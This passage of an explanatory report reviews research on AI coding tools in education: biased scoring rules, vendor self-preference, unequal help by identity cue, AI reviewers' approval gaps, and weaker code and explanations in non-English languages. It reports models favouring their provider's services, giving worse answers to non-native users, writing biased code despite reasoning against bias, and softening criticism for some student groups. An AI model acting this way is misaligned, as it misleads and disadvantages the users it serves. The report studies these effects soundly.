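A program can score zero and still be unfair. The income data has a column for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". A function that ignores sex but uses this column can still treat men and women differently. The paired test won't detect this, because it changes a person's sex but leaves "husband" unchanged.

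### Whether reasoning makes the code fairer

In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine fairly small open models on *FairCoder*'s function-writing tasks, with and without reasoning. The prompts did not mention fairness. They checked the code automatically for rules that gave groups different scores.

Reasoning lowered the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%. For college admissions, the task most like the scholarship example, the share fell from 64% to 37%. But the effect varied widely between models. The share fell from 56% to 7% for Qwen3-32B, but rose from 60% to 64% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

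Much of the average drop in bias may come from worse programs, since a program too broken to contain a working scoring rule would not contain a biased one. The three models whose bias fell most, Llama 2, CodeLlama and Qwen3-32B, also lost the most code quality, as measured by a tool that checks for likely errors and poor style. CodeLlama's quality score fell from 0.47 to 0.14 out of 1. Among the other six models, the average share of biased programs fell only from about 60% to 52%.

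Students cannot tell whether code is fair by reading the model's reasoning. Biased reasoning often preceded biased code, but some models reasoned carefully and still wrote a biased rule. In one example, the reasoning included a warning against disadvantaging certain groups, but the program gave an extra point to any applicant who was male or belonged to a minority.

Sun and colleagues also built a method for reducing bias, ProbeDebias. It detects biased reasoning, has a second model rewrite it, and generates the code from the new version. On *FairCoder* tasks it cut the average share of biased programs from 56% to 9% with almost no loss of quality. On 32 of Ling and colleagues' tasks, which included attributes it had not been trained on, the share fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. With 320 programs in each condition, chance could explain the difference. The method seems to work mainly on the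 kinds of bias it was trained on, and it requires access to the model's reasoning that students using a commercial assistant don't have.

### Popular libraries and the vendor's own services

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library without saying which. The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks did not use NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, but the models used it for 192 of those 305. Each model used fewer than 40 of the thousands of libraries in wide use. The preferences were similar when the researchers worded the instruction less strictly, which suggests that the strict wording was not their main cause.

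A popular library is often a good choice because it is well documented and other people can help with it, but in a first course it can defeat the purpose of an exercise. If a student asks for the average of a list and gets `np.mean(marks)`, the answer is correct but skips the loop the exercise was meant to teach, and it may use a function the course has not covered.

The models also favored Python. They used it in 58% of cases for projects where speed matters and other languages would usually be better, and they never used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. Most first courses prescribe a language, so this matters more in projects where students choose their own. Asking the tool to recommend a language first may not help, because the models' recommendations only weakly predicted what they then used.

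Defaults can also benefit the company that sells the model. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 20 kinds of Python task. Each task needed an outside service, such as storage or messaging, that several companies offer. Ten of the models each had ties to one of these companies. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no such ties and served as a baseline for how often models choose each company's services.

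Six of the ten models chose their own company's services significantly more often than the comparison models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents building ten-file projects, the largest gap was 39.2 points. In one messaging task, Amazon's models used an Amazon service and all the others used Google's. Even models with no tie to Google chose its service, which shows why the comparison is necessary.

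An agent's early choice of services can affect the rest of a project. In the strongest case, when the first file used the affiliated company's services, about 90% of later files for unrelated tasks did too. Keeping to one company can be sensible because the student needs only one account. But a student who asks an agent for a class website may not realize there was a choice until the free allowance runs out or the project has to move.

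### How much of this reaches a course

Most first exercises, such as finding the longest word in a list, leave no room for social bias. An exercise about people is also fairly safe if it states exactly how to score them, because if the tool added a rule about age, the code would give wrong results and could fail the automatic checker. The risk is greater in data and web projects that involve personal information and leave the criteria open. A sign-up form that offers only two genders, as many of Codex's completions did in 2021, could easily pass as finished work.

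The age rule in the scholarship function is much easier to notice than the missing check in the averaging function. A novice who reads `if applicant["age"] < 25` will probably understand it, but may assume that scholarships normally work this way and copy the rule into later programs as good practice. Testing whether the code runs correctly would not correct that assumption. Few class projects make decisions about real people, so the rule is more likely to mislead the student than to harm an applicant.

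This harm is plausible but untested. None of these experiments involved students, and no one appears to have measured how often students receive such rules, notice them or reuse them. The benchmarks show that models can write biased rules when a request supplies the sensitive attributes and leaves the criteria open, but not how often coursework does both. Most of the models in the social-bias tests are several generations older than those students use in late 2026, so the rates of biased code for similar requests may now be quite different.

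Researchers could find out by planting an age rule in otherwise correct code and counting how many students remove it, much as Pădurean and colleagues did with bugs. Unlike in that experiment, the students should get no warning and no failed test, because they would get neither in an ordinary project.

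## Whether help changes with who the student appears to be

In programming, identity cues often change the tone of an AI tool's answer, but there is little evidence so far that they make the code reliably better or worse for any group. An identity cue is anything in a request that suggests who the student is, such as a name, a self-description or a writing style. To find out whether a tool treats users differently, researchers send the same request several times, change only the cue, and compare the answers. A student can expose the age rule in the scholarship function the same way, by scoring two applicants who differ only in age.

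### One question under two names

Suppose a researcher sends a chat assistant a student's question about why the averaging function crashes on `[30, 45]`, 50 times from "Emily" and 50 times from "Lakisha". Someone who cannot see the names then counts the answers that point out the missing check on `count`. If 45 of the answers to Emily and 41 of the answers to Lakisha point it out, the gap is 8 percentage points.

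This gap means little by itself, because the assistant can also answer Emily differently each time. The researcher therefore needs a second batch of 50 answers to Emily. If only 41 of those point out the missing check, Emily's two batches differ as much as the batches for the two names. Let *q(x, c)* be the average quality of the answers to request *x* with cue *c*. The gap *q(x, c)* − *q(x, c′)* is evidence of unequal help only if it is clearly larger than the gap between two batches with the same cue. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) included this control in a test of essay feedback by sending 300 essays a second time unchanged.

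ChatGPT can store names from earlier conversations, so it may have a student's name even if the student doesn't mention it in the current one. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used this feature to test OpenAI's own models. They took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The answers' accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly by gender or race.

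The names occasionally changed what an answer was about. One user asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the mix of teaching and engineering projects shifted with the name. The difference disappeared when "5" was changed to "some". Across all requests, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of answers. OpenAI still lists a test of this kind in its 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6.

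### When a different answer is a better answer

Some differences in help are welcome. If a student mentions being in the second week of a first course, a good answer uses simple words and explains what `None` means. A final-year student would find the same answer slow. But if the tool points out a missing check to only one of them, the other gets worse help.

One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine the two students swapping answers. If both would be worse off, the tool has adapted to them. If one would gain and the other lose, the help was unequal. If neither would care, as with a greeting in a different language, the difference is harmless.

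The swap test requires a decision about what counts as better help. In coursework, it matters whether the answer is correct, whether it finds the student's actual mistake, and how much practice it leaves the student. For example, a tool that gives Emily a hint and Mark the full solution leaves Mark less practice.

A student's experience is relevant to how a tool should explain a loop, but their nationality almost never is. Even a relevant cue may not justify every change. A student with a learning disability may benefit from shorter sentences, but not from fewer comments on their reasoning.

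Students may still get unequal help when their requests contain no cues about who they are. In a test of recommendations, *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) found that leaving race out of the request eliminated racial stereotypes, but the standard answers still suited White users better. Standard programming answers could similarly be better suited to students who already know the usual vocabulary.

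The evidence of unequal quality is clearer outside programming. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected English prompts from 124 people and found that non-native speakers got worse answers when the model recognized, or was told, that they were non-native. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports worse answers for users described as less educated or less proficient in English. These results fail the swap test because nobody would choose a less accurate answer. They concern older models and requests in English, and requests in other languages raise further problems.

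### Eighteen descriptions of a developer

*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest test with programming tasks. It gave 1,055 Python problems of the kind used in programming competitions to two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Eighteen prompts described the developer the model was assisting, and a 19th contained no description. The descriptions combined nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and experience (a junior with one year or a senior with seven). The models produced more than 35,000 usable programs.

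The descriptions often affected what the models wrote. About 65% of Gemini's answers contained a culturally specific greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste", and about a third contained text in the developer's presumed native language, although the prompts were in English. GPT-OSS almost never used such greetings, but it mentioned nationality in 70% of its written reasoning and in 17% of its final answers. None of this was relevant to the problems, but a greeting does not make a program worse.

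These rates may be higher than students would see. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of wording the description and chose the one that produced the most traces. A first-person version beginning "For context: I am", which is closer to what a student might type, produced fewer. But traces were more common on easy problems, which are more like coursework.

Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems when given no description. It solved 1.54 percentage points fewer on average when given one, according to the paper, but the 18 printed results average a drop of about 1.7 points. GPT-OSS improved with a description, solving between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more than the 36.7% it solved without one.

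GPT-OSS improved with all 18 descriptions, which would not be expected if models gave worse help whenever a prompt included the user's identity. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the effects hold across models, which is fair for the traces but not for correctness. A simpler explanation is that adding a sentence to a prompt changes a model's output, in a direction that depends on the model. The experiment cannot test this because it did not include a description of similar length that was unrelated to identity, such as one naming the developer's favorite editor.

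Much of the rise in GPT-OSS's score may come from finishing more answers rather than writing better programs. The model often ran out of space while reasoning, and the scores count unfinished answers as failures. It left 275 problems unfinished when the prompt had no description, but only 177 to 228 when it had one. Among finished answers, about 49.6% were correct without a description and 51.0% with one, so the average gap shrinks from about 4.5 points to 1.4. This comparison is rough because the unfinished problems were mostly hard and differed between prompts.

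The fall for Gemini is also less certain than it looks. Its score was lower with all 18 descriptions, but each was compared with the same single run without a description. If that run happened to score unusually high, every description would appear to lower the score. Gupta and colleagues had checked repeated runs on only 30 problems, where a change of 1.54 points would be less than half a problem.

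Only one of Gemini's 18 drops in score was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the user was described as an Indian, non-binary junior developer, Gemini solved 64.0% of the problems, 3.6 points fewer than without a description. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.51, but this uses only the 118 problems on which the two runs differed. Gemini solved 40 of these only with the description and 78 only without it. The usual calculation, which includes all the problems, gives an odds ratio of about 0.85.

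### Junior and senior developers

To judge fairness, it is more useful to compare the results for different student descriptions with each other than with the results for the prompt without a description. Every real student has characteristics that could be described, so the prompt without a description does not represent a better-treated group. The table averages the printed results by group and gives the change in percentage points from the prompt without a description.

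| Developer described as | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −2.2 | +4.3 |
| Senior | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| A woman | −1.6 | +4.8 |
| A man | −1.5 | +4.2 |
| Non-binary | −1.8 | +4.6 |
| Brazilian | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Indian | −1.7 | +4.5 |
| Spanish | −1.2 | +5.2 |

Both models did slightly better for seniors than for juniors, by 1.1 points for Gemini and 0.6 for GPT-OSS. With nationality and gender held constant, Gemini did better for the senior in eight of nine pairs and GPT-OSS in seven. This comparison does not depend on the run without a description, so it is better evidence than the headline figures. It is also the result most relevant to coursework, since most students would describe themselves as beginners. But the gap is about one problem in 100 or less, and unfinished answers may again explain part of it for GPT-OSS.

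The nationalities also came out in the same order for both models, with gaps of about one point between the Spanish and Brazilian descriptions. There was no consistent gap between women and men. Gupta and colleagues did not test these group averages, and differences this small could be due to chance.

Gemini's code also scored lower for juniors on the maintainability index, a formula that combines a program's length, complexity and number of operations and variables. The average was 75.6 without a description, about 3 points lower for seniors and more than 7 points lower for juniors. The abstract calls the differences in maintainability negligible, but the detailed results include several medium and two large ones. GPT-OSS showed no significant differences.

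This case is hard to judge with the swap test. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Gemini wrote longer, more explanatory code for juniors, which the index penalizes. A beginner might prefer a program with one step per line to a compact expression that scores higher. But if the extra code only adds complexity, the beginner has received a worse program. The index score doesn't show which is true, and nobody asked beginners to read the programs.

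### Gendered prompts and AI reviewers

A student's own way of writing is a more natural cue than a name or description. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, March 2026) examined this cue in three small experiments.

Researchers first collected real programming conversations from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more personal pronouns and more hedges, such as "can you". These differences were too small to reveal much about any one person. A model trained to guess gender was right for 62% of new prompts, while always guessing "man" would have been right for 58%. Seven AI models wrote code from a sample of the prompts, and its quality did not differ by the gender of the person who wrote the prompt.

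In the second experiment, men and women used an AI tool of their choice to write a password checker and repair a function that counts valid hashtags. Their code did not differ significantly in correctness, complexity, style or length. The unit-test pass rate was 38.5% for women and 43.1% for men, a gap that chance could easily explain. Eleven AI models then reviewed each program and either approved it or requested changes. They approved women's code 70.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for men's.

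| Provider of the reviewing models | Women's code approved | Men's code approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84.6% | 81.9% | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 76.9% | 72.8% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek | 65.0% | 54.6% | 10.4 |
| Groq (running Llama models) | 52.6% | 36.2% | 16.4 |

Only the gap for the Llama models was statistically significant on its own, and only just (p = 0.04).

The main results table lists 58 programs by women and 39 by men, but an appendix reverses these numbers. The appendix is almost certainly right, because the text reports 429 reviews of women's code and 638 of men's, which is exactly 11 reviews per program if women wrote 39 and men wrote 58. The column headings in the main table are probably swapped.

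Even the corrected count does not fit the description of the participants. If 26.5% of the 59 were women, as reported in the text, about 16 women took part. With two tasks each, they could have submitted at most 32 programs.

Janzen and colleagues found that AI models approved women's code more often, but their evidence does not establish the systematic bias they describe. The printed instructions gave the models only the code, not the programmer's gender, so their decisions must have depended on something in the programs. Women's code was slightly simpler and more maintainable on average, and these differences, though not statistically significant, could have affected the decisions. The overall test also treats the 1,067 reviews as independent, although they cover only 97 programs. If a few programs by women happened to be easy to approve, all 11 models could have approved them.

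For the third experiment, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. The "male" version requested, for example, a "decisive, optimized" solution, while the "female" version politely requested a "clear, well-documented" one with brief comments. Some versions also introduced the user as Jack or Sarah, a computer science undergraduate. The code from all versions passed between 54% and 57% of the tests, with no significant difference. The "female" prompts produced longer and more maintainable code, but they had asked for readable, commented code, so this result is not evidence of how the models treat women.

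These experiments give little reason to think that women receive worse programs, but they suggest that AI reviewers can differ in how they judge similar code, which would matter if a course used them for marking. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether writing style alone affects AI marks, including in programming.

### Tutors for simulated school pupils

A correct program is only part of good help. The benchmark *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, September 2026) measured how five AI tutors taught mathematics, physics and chemistry, but it did not cover programming. Each tutor guided a simulated pupil aged about 13 to 15 through a problem. The same small language model always played the pupil, with instructions to struggle, make mistakes and ask for the answer. Only the tutor's information about the pupil changed, for example from "female" to "male"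 or from "native-born" to "immigrant".

Another model then judged every reply on five points: whether the tutor recognized the pupil's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the pupil something specific to do, and softened its corrections. These points are much closer to what a programming student needs from a tutor than a test of finished code is.

Zhao and colleagues measure gaps with the rank-biserial correlation, *r*. For each problem, they subtract one group's score from the other's, then rank the differences by size. They add up the ranks of the differences that favor each group, giving *W*⁺ and *W*⁻, and calculate *r* = (*W*⁺ − *W*⁻) / (*W*⁺ + *W*⁻). An *r* of 0 means neither group is favored overall, and 1 or −1 means every difference favors the same group. They treat values of at least 0.10 in either direction as meaningful.

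The study concludes that cues about first language and immigration produced larger gaps than cues about gender and family income. The most extreme results, all in physics, fit this conclusion. The two largest gaps were 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration, both with a DeepSeek model, and GPT-5-mini had a gap of 0.21 for first language. But averaged over all five tutors and three subjects, the reported gaps are 0.12 for first language, 0.10 for both income and immigration, and 0.08 for gender, so only first language stands out, and only slightly.

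These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so opposite differences don't cancel out and the averages would be above zero by chance alone. The detailed results give better evidence that language matters. For first language, 21 of 75 confidence intervals exclude zero, compared with 10 of 75 for gender. Chance would produce about four in each set.

In physics, DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini recognized mistakes more often for one language group, while TutorRL, a model trained for teaching, did so more often for the other. The results therefore do not show that tutors consistently favored native English speakers. A school could not correct for this with a general rule, because the disadvantaged group would depend on which tutor it bought.

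TutorRL's developers built it from Qwen2.5-7B, another of the five tutors, so comparing the two models can help test whether training for teaching makes a model fairer. In all three subjects, TutorRL had smaller gaps by family income than Qwen but larger ones by first language. In mathematics, the income gap fell from 0.11 to 0.09 and the language gap rose from 0.07 to 0.14. Zhao and colleagues say the training redistributed bias instead of removing it. One pair of models can't show that such training always has this effect, but the result is a reason to test teaching tools separately.

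### More praise and less criticism

A study of essay feedback suggests how unequal teaching might show up in a model's wording. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. The researchers added one sentence about the student to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American", and left the essay unchanged. They then identified which words became more or less common in the feedback.

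Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or having a learning disability got more praise and less constructive criticism. The word "love" was more common in comments to girls, and "powerful" was typical of comments to Black students. White students got more comments on evidence and argument, and boys got more on evidence and reasoning. Tan and colleagues note that human teachers also sometimes praise minority students too much and hold back criticism, partly because they fear seeming racist.

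Not every description of a student led to more praise. Students described as low achievers got short spelling and grammar corrections, while high achievers were more likely to get suggestions for developing their ideas. Students described as English language learners also got more grammar corrections and fewer comments on their arguments. Words typical of feedback to these learners made up 4.9% of the counted words when the prompt didn't describe the student, and 3.8 percentage points more when it said the student was an English language learner. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

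The swap test shows why praise can be a problem. A student whose argument lacks evidence would be better off being told so, even if that comment is less pleasant to read. A similar case in programming would be a friendly review of the averaging function that praises its clear variable names but doesn't mention the list that makes it crash. The student would probably be satisfied with this review, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem.

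Nobody has shown that this happens with code. An automatic checker would limit the harm, because it reports the same failed test to everyone. The risk is greater for comments on design, readability and project reports, where the student has no failed test to compare with the praise.

### What an audit of programming help would need

No one appears to have tested whether programming help changes with the cues in real students' own requests. Gupta and colleagues used competition problems and invented developers, and EduFair-Bench used invented pupils in other subjects. Janzen and colleagues came closest with a collection of real prompts, but their gender comparison covered only 28 people, most of them too experienced to represent novices.

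In ordinary use, cues to a student's identity are often less obvious than a sentence about nationality. They include a name at the top of a submitted file, variable names in Spanish, an unusual phrase in a question, and facts the assistant stored weeks earlier. Because some of these cues are weaker than an explicit description, experiments that state identity outright may exaggerate its effect on the help students receive. Other cues accumulate over a term, which an experiment using a single request cannot reproduce.

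To test whether a tool helps students differently because of who they appear to be, researchers could collect real first messages, with the students' permission, and send each one repeatedly with different names or stored facts about the student. Markers who could not see these details would check whether each answer found the mistake and how much of the work it left to the student. Comparing the answers that different students receive would not be enough, because if beginners ask vaguer questions than experienced students, they will get vaguer answers even from a tool that treats everyone alike.

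Eloundou and colleagues point out that this works only for the first message, because a different answer would have led the student to write a different reply. To see whether small differences add up over a conversation, researchers would have to randomly assign real students to assistants with or without access to their stored details, then compare the groups on a test taken without assistance.

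## Students who ask in languages other than English

A student who asks an AI tool for help in Japanese, Finnish or Hindi sometimes gets worse code than one who asks in English. The size of the gap depends on the tool and the exercise, and English does not always give the best results. Explanations may be a bigger problem for learners, because the models researchers have tested made far more mistakes when explaining code in languages other than English. Asking in another language changes almost every word the tool has to work with, whereas mentioning a first language only gives it a cue about the student's identity.

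### English keywords and English training text

When a program tries to access the fourth item of a three-item list, Python prints `list index out of range`, whatever language the student speaks. Keywords such as `while` and `return` are also in English, as are most documentation and forum answers. A beginner with limited English has to work out what the English words mean while learning the programming concept.

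It is unclear how much this slows learning. *A Multilingual Python Programming Language* (2025) cites research on more than 15,000 users of Scratch, a programming platform for learners, in which novices who used keywords in their own language learned new concepts faster. But *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (Prather, Leinonen and colleagues, 2024) cites other studies in which teaching students in their native language did not seem to affect what they learned.

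Models also have much less text to learn from in most other languages than in English. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) reports that English makes up about 49.5% of web content and Bengali less than 0.5%, although roughly 4% of the world's people speak Bengali. The paper estimates that major training collections contain 67 times as much English as Bengali, but this figure is rough because it compares two different collections. Models tend to break Bengali into smaller pieces than English. In the paper's illustration, `list index out of range` takes five pieces in English and 13 in Bengali, so each Bengali piece carries less meaning.

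### The same problems in three languages

The largest comparison of code is *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues, September 2026), which gave seven models programming problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. The problems came from AtCoder and LeetCode, which are programming-contest sites, and BigCodeBench, a collection of more practical tasks. Where a source did not offer all three languages, native speakers corrected a machine translation.

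The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed every test. For each model and difficulty level, they subtracted the score in the worst language from the score in the best. The table gives the median gap in percentage points and excludes Copilot, which they could not test consistently. They counted DeepSeek-V3.2 as closed, although its developer publishes its weights.

| Source | Problems | Languages the source supports | Gap, closed models | Gap, open models |
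|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 756 | English, Japanese | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| LeetCode | 100 | English, Chinese | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| BigCodeBench | 288 | English | 11.5 | 3.6 |

These gaps probably overstate the effect of language. Each is the difference between the best and worst of three scores, so chance alone would produce a gap. The LeetCode figures also come from few problems, and at the hardest level the 15.6-point gap is five problems out of 32. One BigCodeBench result looks like a technical fault. GPT-4o solved 57.3% of the tasks in Japanese but only 28.8% in English, while Llama 3, generally a much weaker model, solved 41.7% in English.

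Models often solved the most problems when asked in English, but not always. On the hardest AtCoder problems, o3-mini solved 63.5% in Japanese and 50.3% in English. On LeetCode's medium problems, DeepSeek solved 86.5% in Chinese, 82.7% in English and 68.6% in Japanese. Models usually did best in a language that the problem's site officially supports.

One likely reason is that models learn from the solutions and discussions people publish in those languages, so a model may partly remember the answer to a problem in its original wording. A student with a newly written assignment would not get this advantage. Small flaws in the translations could also have lowered scores in the other languages, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

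For a first course, the easiest AtCoder problems are the most relevant. GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek solved between 92.6% and 95.8% of them in English, Japanese and Chinese, so a student who asks one of these models for a simple function in Japanese or Chinese is almost as likely to get a correct answer as one who asks in English. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a smaller model that people can run on their own computers, solved 87.8% in English but 76.7% in Japanese.

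### Why translating the question can backfire

One remedy is to translate the question into a language the model handles better. Tokumasu and colleagues tried this with Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o. They did not correct the translations, because a student in a hurry would not. The table shows the median change in percentage points compared with asking in the original language.

| Translation | Closed models | Open models |
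|---|---|---|
| AtCoder into English | −5.3 | +3.2 |
| AtCoder into Japanese | −10.3 | −4.3 |
| LeetCode into English | +6.2 | +6.3 |
| LeetCode into Chinese | +1.9 | +6.9 |
| BigCodeBench into English | +2.4 | +0.2 |

Tokumasu and colleagues suggest that translation fails on AtCoder because its problems are long and often contain story elements. In a sample of hard problems, 37 of 50 from AtCoder had story elements, compared with 16 of 32 from LeetCode. The typical AtCoder problem was also more than twice as long as the typical LeetCode problem.

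In one AtCoder problem, two people want certain numbers of slices from a round cake cut into 16, and neither may take two adjacent slices. The program must decide whether both can have what they want, which is possible if neither wants more than eight. DeepSeek wrongly applied the rule to the uneaten slices too, so its program would answer no even if each person wanted one slice, because some of the 14 left over would be adjacent.

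Stories cannot be the whole explanation, because the open models improved on the same translated problems. The detailed results suggest different causes for o3-mini and DeepSeek. On the second-hardest level, o3-mini solved 79.9% of problems in Japanese, 67.7% with AtCoder's own English text, and 63% to 66% with machine-translated English, so most of its drop came from losing its advantage in Japanese. DeepSeek solved 79.9% with AtCoder's English but only 42% to 55% with the machine translation, which suggests that translation damaged the problems or that something else went wrong in those runs. GPT-4o's scores changed much less.

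The open models gained more from translation. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 49.7% of the second-easiest problems when they were in Japanese and between 70% and 76% when they were translated into English. It did better with imperfect English than with good Japanese. Translation is therefore most worth trying with a weaker model and a short exercise. With a strong model, a student who translates a long assignment sheet risks losing a condition and may gain nothing.

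### Languages with less training data

Tokumasu and colleagues also translated the AtCoder problems into five languages that each have less than 1% as much text as English in a large public collection of web pages. The table gives the percentage of the easiest problems that each model solved.

| Model | English | Slovak | Finnish | Thai | Norwegian | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.6 | 77.2 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 34.9 | 23.3 |
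| o3-mini | 94.7 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7 | 81.0 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 85.2 | 93.1 |

These losses are much larger than those for Japanese and Chinese, and they affect even simple problems. But no native speaker checked the translations, so bad wording may cause some of the loss. It cannot explain GPT-4o's result in Bulgarian, because DeepSeek solved 93.1% from the same text. A shortage of Bulgarian training text does not explain that result well either, so a Bulgarian student would have learned more from trying a second tool than from knowing how much Bulgarian text is on the web.

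*Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) reports equally uneven results. The study used 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from real software projects, and native speakers corrected the translations into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. In Python, all three models did better in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o mini, for example, passed 30.0% of the time in Chinese and 23.4% in English. This advantage largely disappeared when the models had to write whole classes, which are units of code with several connected functions.

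The worst result was for Java, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 37.1% of the time in English but only 17.9% in Hindi. Fewer of its programs compiled when the request was in Hindi (33.9%, compared with 49.0% in English), so much of the drop probably came from code that could not run. A student would notice this kind of failure immediately, though a beginner might not be able to fix it.

Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may have smaller gaps. Scores on simple exercises in widely used languages were already close to the maximum, so new tests would be most useful in languages with less training data.

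### Correct code with a wrong explanation

All these scores measure whether the code works, but a learner also needs to know why it works. A student can run a program without understanding the language of its comments, but checking an explanation is harder. If the assistant says in fluent Chinese that the averaging function returns `None` whenever nobody passed, a student who believes this will have no reason to test it with `[30, 45]`.

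*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on explanations. The researchers removed a comment from each of 500 code files per language and had five models generate the missing comments. Native speakers with programming experience judged the generated comments. The table shows their judgments of CodeGemma, the most accurate of the five models in English.

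| Language | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Dutch | 60% | 20% | 21% |
| Polish | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| Greek | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Chinese | 11% | 44% | 45% |

The Chinese result is surprising because Chinese is much more common in training data than Greek or Polish. It partly reflects a strict standard, since a correct comment had to contain everything in the original. But the main problem was invented content, not omissions. Across the five models, the judges found 1,639 cases of invented content and only 17 language errors in the Chinese comments, compared with 406 cases of invented content in the English ones.

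The Greek comments had 979 language errors, about 15 times as many as the English ones. A Greek student would notice many of these and might distrust the tool. The Chinese comments were more dangerous for a learner because they read well but were often false.

The models were small, had no training in answering questions, and had to complete comments in existing files. By default, they wrote almost all comments in English, so Katzy and colleagues supplied the first few fragments of each comment. Current chat assistants explain code far better, so the 11% is a poor guide to the answers a Chinese student gets from them today. Still, the result shows that tests of code alone can miss a serious weakness. Asking another AI model to check the explanation may not help much, because the AI judges in this study also missed important errors of language and meaning.

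A correct explanation may still mix languages. Afrin and colleagues found that models often mixed English comments with comments in the language of the request, sometimes within one program. This is inconvenient for a professional, but a beginner who asked in Hindi because their English is weak may not understand the English comments.

### What students gain from asking in their own language

Many students can get answers in their own language only from an AI tool, even if those answers are flawed. Few courses have a tutor available who speaks Korean or Arabic, especially late at night. Asking in English does not fully solve the problem, since Reusens and colleagues found that models gave non-native speakers worse answers even to English questions.

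Villegas Molina, Montalvo and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLM Tutoring Systems for Non-Native English Speakers in Introductory CS Courses*, followed 170 students in a fast-paced Java course in North America, 61 of them non-native speakers. For five weeks, students could use a teaching tool called CodeHelp. It always answered in English until the researchers had its developer change this.

Non-native speakers signed up about as often as native speakers but asked fewer questions, 7.3 each compared with 9.8. Only 25 of their 269 questions (9%) were not in English, and most of those included English programming terms. One student explained that they had learned everything in English and did not know the terms in their own language.

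The students still valued the tool. One found typing to it easier than speaking to a tutor, and another liked not waiting in a queue. The main benefit for these students was that they could ask in imperfect English without embarrassment. But they had programmed before and had chosen to study in English, so beginners elsewhere might use their own language much more. The study did not measure whether anyone learned more.

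Prather and colleagues studied students in Portugal, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia who looked at examples of what a program should do, then described it in their own language (Portuguese, Chinese or Arabic) so that a model could write it. On the first problem, 21 of 22 Portuguese speakers and all 12 Chinese speakers succeeded, compared with 27 of 42 Arabic speakers, although the paper elsewhere gives the size of the Arabic group as 34. 5% of the prompts in Arabic produced a correct program, compared with 18% of those in Portuguese.

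Arabic may not be the reason for this gap. The groups came from different courses, the Chinese speakers were postgraduates, and no group did the same exercises in English for comparison. Some failures also had little to do with how well the model understood the request, because the tests called a function by its English name, such as `scramble`, and a good description could fail if the student did not state that name.

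Several students said they could express themselves better in their own language, but ChatGPT understood them less well when they used it. One Chinese speaker saw an advantage in English because writing it slowly made them organize their thoughts, whereas in Chinese they left things out. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the easier language is not always better practice.

Students can also use their own language to show what they understand. *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024) describes exercises in which a student explains a piece of code, GPT-4o writes a program from the explanation, and tests check whether that program does the same thing as the original code. Students need not lose marks for awkward phrasing, because only the program is tested. Prather and colleagues report that this worked well in several Indian languages, though many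 students still preferred English for technical precision.

*Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (Shen, Ai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a tutor built for Mandarin speakers in a data science course. The tutor translates a question into English, searches the course materials, and answers in both languages with a glossary of technical terms. Translation has a clearer purpose here than in the contest problems, because the course materials are in English. For programming questions, searching with the translated question found on average 8.2 of the ten passages that the original English question found, compared with 6.8 when searching in Mandarin.

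The researchers tested the tutor on 91 real forum questions and judged 83.5% of the answers helpful. The Mandarin was good in 76.9% of answers, and most of the rest were partly or entirely in English. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the glossary was adequate, 64% and 88%. The glossary could help students like the one who did not know the terms in their own language, but no students have used the tutor yet. The test questions were carefully edited Mandarin translations of English posts, which may be easier to answer than what a confused beginner would type.

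## Fairness between students in access, benefit and marking

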